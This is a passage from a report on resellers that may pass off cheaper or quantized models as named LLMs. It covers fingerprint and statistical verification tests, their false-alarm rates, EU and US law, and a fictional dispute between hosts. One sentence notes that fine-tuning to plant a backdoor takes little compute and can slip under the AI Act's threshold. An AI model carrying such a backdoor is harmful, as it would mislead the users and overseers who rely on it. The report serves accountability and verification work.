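1. Send at least 24 LLMmap probes. The endpoint fails if the closest match is another model, or if its distance from the claimed model's fingerprint is more than 1.25 times the official endpoint's distance.
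2. Run the MMD test with a significance level chosen in advance, such as 5%.
3. Repeat a benchmark in at least three sessions. The endpoint fails if the standard deviation of its accuracy exceeds 5%, or if its response times vary too much.
4. Check the seller's legal identity and registration.

Researchers should not use an endpoint that fails any check to represent the named model in a paper. This rule is sensible for deciding which endpoints to avoid, but it would be a poor way to identify cheats. At the error rates the team measured on known endpoints, the first two checks would together flag about 7.5% of genuine endpoints, if their errors are independent. The distance limit could add more false alarms. OpenAI's own GPT-5-mini endpoint had a mean distance of 14.57 and a standard deviation of 3.82, so a single run could easily exceed the limit of 18.2.

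Researchers should repeat a few probes every day or every few thousand requests, because a reseller can change its supplier after passing the first test. They should also publish the endpoint's address, the claimed version and the dates of access, and keep the raw responses so that others can examine them.

Zhang and colleagues want conferences to tell reviewers that an undisclosed or unverified third-party API is a risk to reproducibility, much like a dataset of unknown origin. Checking an API beforehand is cheaper than repeating a study. In an illustrative calculation, they assume that 30% of the 187 papers they found, or about 56, need new experiments. If each paper required $50 to $500 in API charges and 40 hours of work, the new experiments would cost $115,000 to $140,000 in total.

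Developers could reduce the demand for shadow APIs by offering academic prices and sponsored access. Researchers in countries where a developer can't sell could work with co-authors elsewhere who query the official API. For studies that don't need a leading closed-weight model, the team also suggests running open-weight models on the researchers' own hardware or using hosts with attested hardware. Wider access would help researchers who now use shadow APIs because of price or location, but it wouldn't deter a seller whose customers want a 90% discount.

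### European contract law

The European Union's Digital Content Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/770*, 2019) applies when a consumer pays a trader for digital content or a digital service, and can also apply when the consumer provides personal data instead of money. The product must match the contract's description and have the qualities a consumer can reasonably expect, taking public advertising into account. A seller that advertises Kestrel and supplies a cheaper model would probably fail both requirements.

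Under Article 12, if a fault in a one-off purchase, such as a paid download, becomes apparent within a year, the trader has to prove that the product conformed to the contract when supplied. For a continuing service, such as an API subscription, the trader bears this burden throughout the contract. A consumer who receives a non-conforming product can ask the trader to correct it and, under certain conditions, get a price reduction or end the contract.

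Consumers have to cooperate in checking whether their own equipment caused the fault. If they refuse, and the trader clearly told them about this duty before the contract, the burden of proof shifts to them. They probably also need more than a suspicion, because the rule concerns a fault that "becomes apparent". It is unclear whether one failed statistical test would be enough.

A host that serves 4-bit weights can avoid the objective quality standard only if it tells the consumer specifically about the difference and the consumer accepts it expressly and separately. Mentioning the weights in its general terms isn't enough.

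The directive defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade, business or profession, so a hobbyist who buys API access qualifies but a start-up doesn't. Free open-source software is also outside the directive if the supplier uses any personal data only to improve that software's security, compatibility or interoperability. National lawmakers can't simply extend the rule within the directive's scope. For example, under a recital published by the Council of the European Union, they may not add different rules on reversing the burden of proof.

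### Product liability

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. An injured person can claim against a manufacturer even without a contract, according to heise online's *Software providers beware*.

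The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

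Suppose a patient is injured after a medical program gives dangerous advice, and evidence suggests that the program's supplier had switched to a cheaper model. The patient could ask for the supplier's records without first proving the switch. Proof of the switch alone would not establish liability. The patient would still have to show, or the court would have to presume, that the program was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury.

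The directive doesn't help someone whose only complaint is that they paid for one model and received another. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and damage to data that isn't used professionally. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, and its recitals exclude pure economic loss. Only natural persons can be the injured party, so a company can't use the directive to recover its own lost revenue.

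Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity, and uploading such software to an open repository doesn't by itself change that. If a company builds Cedar's free model into a commercial product, the company can be liable for defects in the model even though Cedar isn't. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially also counts as its manufacturer. A weight file on its own may not count as software, because the recitals say that information isn't a product.

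### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation for regulators and for companies that build on those models. Prighter's *Annex XII* lists the model's release date and methods of distribution among the details these companies must be given, which could help them recognise an official source. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

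The duties in the FAQ don't require a developer to sign its weights or a host to show which weights produced an answer. Developers of free and open-source models can also be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

People who modify a model rarely take on these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't legally binding, treat them as the model's provider only if the change uses more than one-third of the original training compute. If Alder trained its model with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, Birch would become the provider only if its fine-tuning used more than about 3.3 × 10²³. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure use a fixed threshold instead. Freshfields, a law firm, gives this as one-third of 10²⁵ operations for models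 with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for others.

This threshold is a poor guide to whether a copy is still genuine. Quantization uses very little compute, and fine-tuning a model to plant a backdoor can use very little too. Cedar could therefore change a model's behavior in harmful ways and stay far below the threshold. Even a modifier who crosses it has to document only the modification.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected hardware sold there. Most of its duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to exercise due diligence when they use components from others, including free ones, so a company that ships someone else's model inside a product should have a reason to check its source. The act covers products sold to businesses as well as consumers, but largely exempts free software supplied outside a commercial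 activity. It doesn't set a burden of proof for disputes about which model a customer received.

### US rules on deceptive claims

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC doesn't have to show that a seller intended to deceive, and it expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. A host that advertises a named model should therefore already have evidence that it runs that model, which is close to a duty of proof.

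Zhang and colleagues compare their term "deceptive model claim" to regulators' concerns about unsupported claims for AI products. The FTC can also act when the misled customers are small businesses, but customers can't sue under Section 5 themselves, so they depend on the FTC, state law or their contracts. Ristea and Mavroudis write that California's law on leading AI models also requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification".

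| Law | Does it protect business customers? | Does it cover free downloads? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Directive | No | Usually not, if the software is open-source |
| Product Liability Directive | Not for their own losses | Only if the supply is commercial |
| AI Act | Companies that build on a model can get documentation | Partly, with exemptions for many open-source models |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, through security requirements | Mostly only if the supply is commercial |
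| US ban on deceptive practices | Sometimes, through the FTC | Possibly, if a business makes the false claim |

### What developers' terms allow

A business customer's strongest protection is therefore likely to be its contract, but contracts do little to protect customers of shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues report that official terms prohibit the resale of API keys. Anthropic doesn't allow sales in regions it doesn't support, and OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that access or resell its API from unsupported countries. A reseller that breaks these terms can't easily ask the developer to confirm that its answers are genuine, and can't show a customer its bills from the developer without revealing the breach.

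Other terms may discourage customers from testing. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions at six of the nine developers. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete, which the researchers think could extend to benchmarking. A customer who checks what it has bought isn't obviously competing with the seller, so the count of six may overstate the obstacle. Among hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", even though it was the only host in the survey to disclose its precision settings.

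Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Lawmakers should let them give notice after the test, because a dishonest host that knew about it beforehand could serve the genuine model until the test ended. A business checking its own supplier might need separate protection, since its purpose is commercial.

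### Objections to a duty of proof

Requiring every host to use attested hardware or cryptographic proofs could drive out small hosts and volunteers, because only large companies could afford to comply. Basic records are much cheaper. A host can log the digest of the weights it loads, the precision, the system prompt and the sampling settings. A volunteer who quantizes a model can publish the conversion settings so that someone else can repeat the work. The law could require records from anyone who sells access, and require only honest labelling from unpaid volunteers.

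Hosts' system prompts, routing and software may be trade secrets. That is a good reason to limit who sees records of them, but it does little to justify keeping no records. Hosts can disclose some facts without giving away secrets. For example, a digest of a prompt shows whether the prompt changed without revealing its contents. An auditor or court can inspect the rest in confidence. Article 53 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets in developers' documentation, and the Product Liability Directive lets courts protect them too.

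Verification could also make everyone more dependent on large firms. A small host might need a developer's signature, a big company's login service and a cloud provider's hardware to prove it is honest. A developer that sells access to its own model would then have power over competitors that host the same model. Open signature formats help, because a developer can sign with its own key and anyone can check the signature. Customers should also be able to choose among several independent auditors, and a host without an expensive certificate shouldn't automatically count as dishonest.

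The last objection is that noisy tests will lead to false accusations. This is a good reason to separate the evidence a customer needs to request records from the evidence it needs to prove fraud.

### A disputed test result

Suppose Dogwood also sells access to Alder's open-weight model. Hazel, a fictional translation firm, compares Dogwood's answers with answers generated from Alder's weights, and the test rejects Dogwood's claim at the 5% level. Hazel accuses Dogwood of running a cheaper model.

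The chance that Dogwood is cheating depends on how common cheating is, as well as on the test's error rates. On CISPA's known endpoints, the MMD test flagged about 5% of the genuine ones and 81% of the substitutes. With those rates, testing 1,000 hosts would give these results on average:

| Share of hosts that cheat | Cheating hosts flagged | Honest hosts flagged | Chance that a flagged host cheats |
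|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 5% | 41 | 48 | 46% |
| 20% | 162 | 40 | 80% |

If 5% of hosts like Dogwood cheat, Hazel's result raises the chance that Dogwood is one of them from 5% to 46%. That is a good reason to investigate, but Dogwood is still slightly more likely to be honest.

The result is weaker if Hazel has run the test many times. A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of flagging an honest host at least once in a year. Hazel should therefore report every test it ran, including those that Dogwood passed. To keep the yearly chance of any false alarm below 5%, Hazel would need a threshold of about 0.1% per test.

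Hazel could instead repeat the test once with new prompts. If the errors in the two tests are independent, only 0.25% of honest hosts would fail both, compared with about 66% of cheating hosts. If 5% of hosts cheat, a host that fails twice would have a 93% chance of being a cheat.

But the errors may not be independent. An added system prompt can make an honest host fail every time. Suppose a fifth of honest hosts use some harmless setting that always makes them fail the test. Of the 1,000 hosts, about 192 honest ones and 33 cheating ones would then fail twice, so only 15% of the hosts that failed twice would be cheating. Repeating the test can show that Dogwood's answers differ from the reference, but it can't show why.

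Dogwood's records might show whether its copy is genuine. Hazel should ask for the digest of the weights Dogwood loaded, the precision, the template, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the log of where its requests went. Producing these would take Dogwood little effort if it already keeps them, whereas a false finding of fraud could ruin its business. So it is fair to require the records on much weaker evidence than a finding of fraud would need.

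Suppose the records show that Dogwood added a short system prompt a week before the test. Hazel can add the same prompt to its reference model and test again. If the difference disappears, the prompt probably caused it. Hazel might still have a complaint if the contract promised an unmodified service, but it would have no good evidence that Dogwood substituted another model. If the difference remains, Hazel can ask Dogwood to let an independent auditor replay some of the disputed requests.

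If Dogwood refused to produce records, or hadn't kept any, Hazel would have a good reason to find another host, but it wouldn't have proved fraud. To prove fraud, Hazel would need evidence, such as routing logs and internal messages, that Dogwood ran a different model and that someone there knew the claim was false.

Hazel is a business, so the Digital Content Directive doesn't put the burden of proof on Dogwood. Hazel's next contract could put that burden on the host. It could name the model version and precision, require the host to keep configuration records for 90 days, and entitle Hazel to a refund if the host fails two agreed tests and can't produce records that explain the results.
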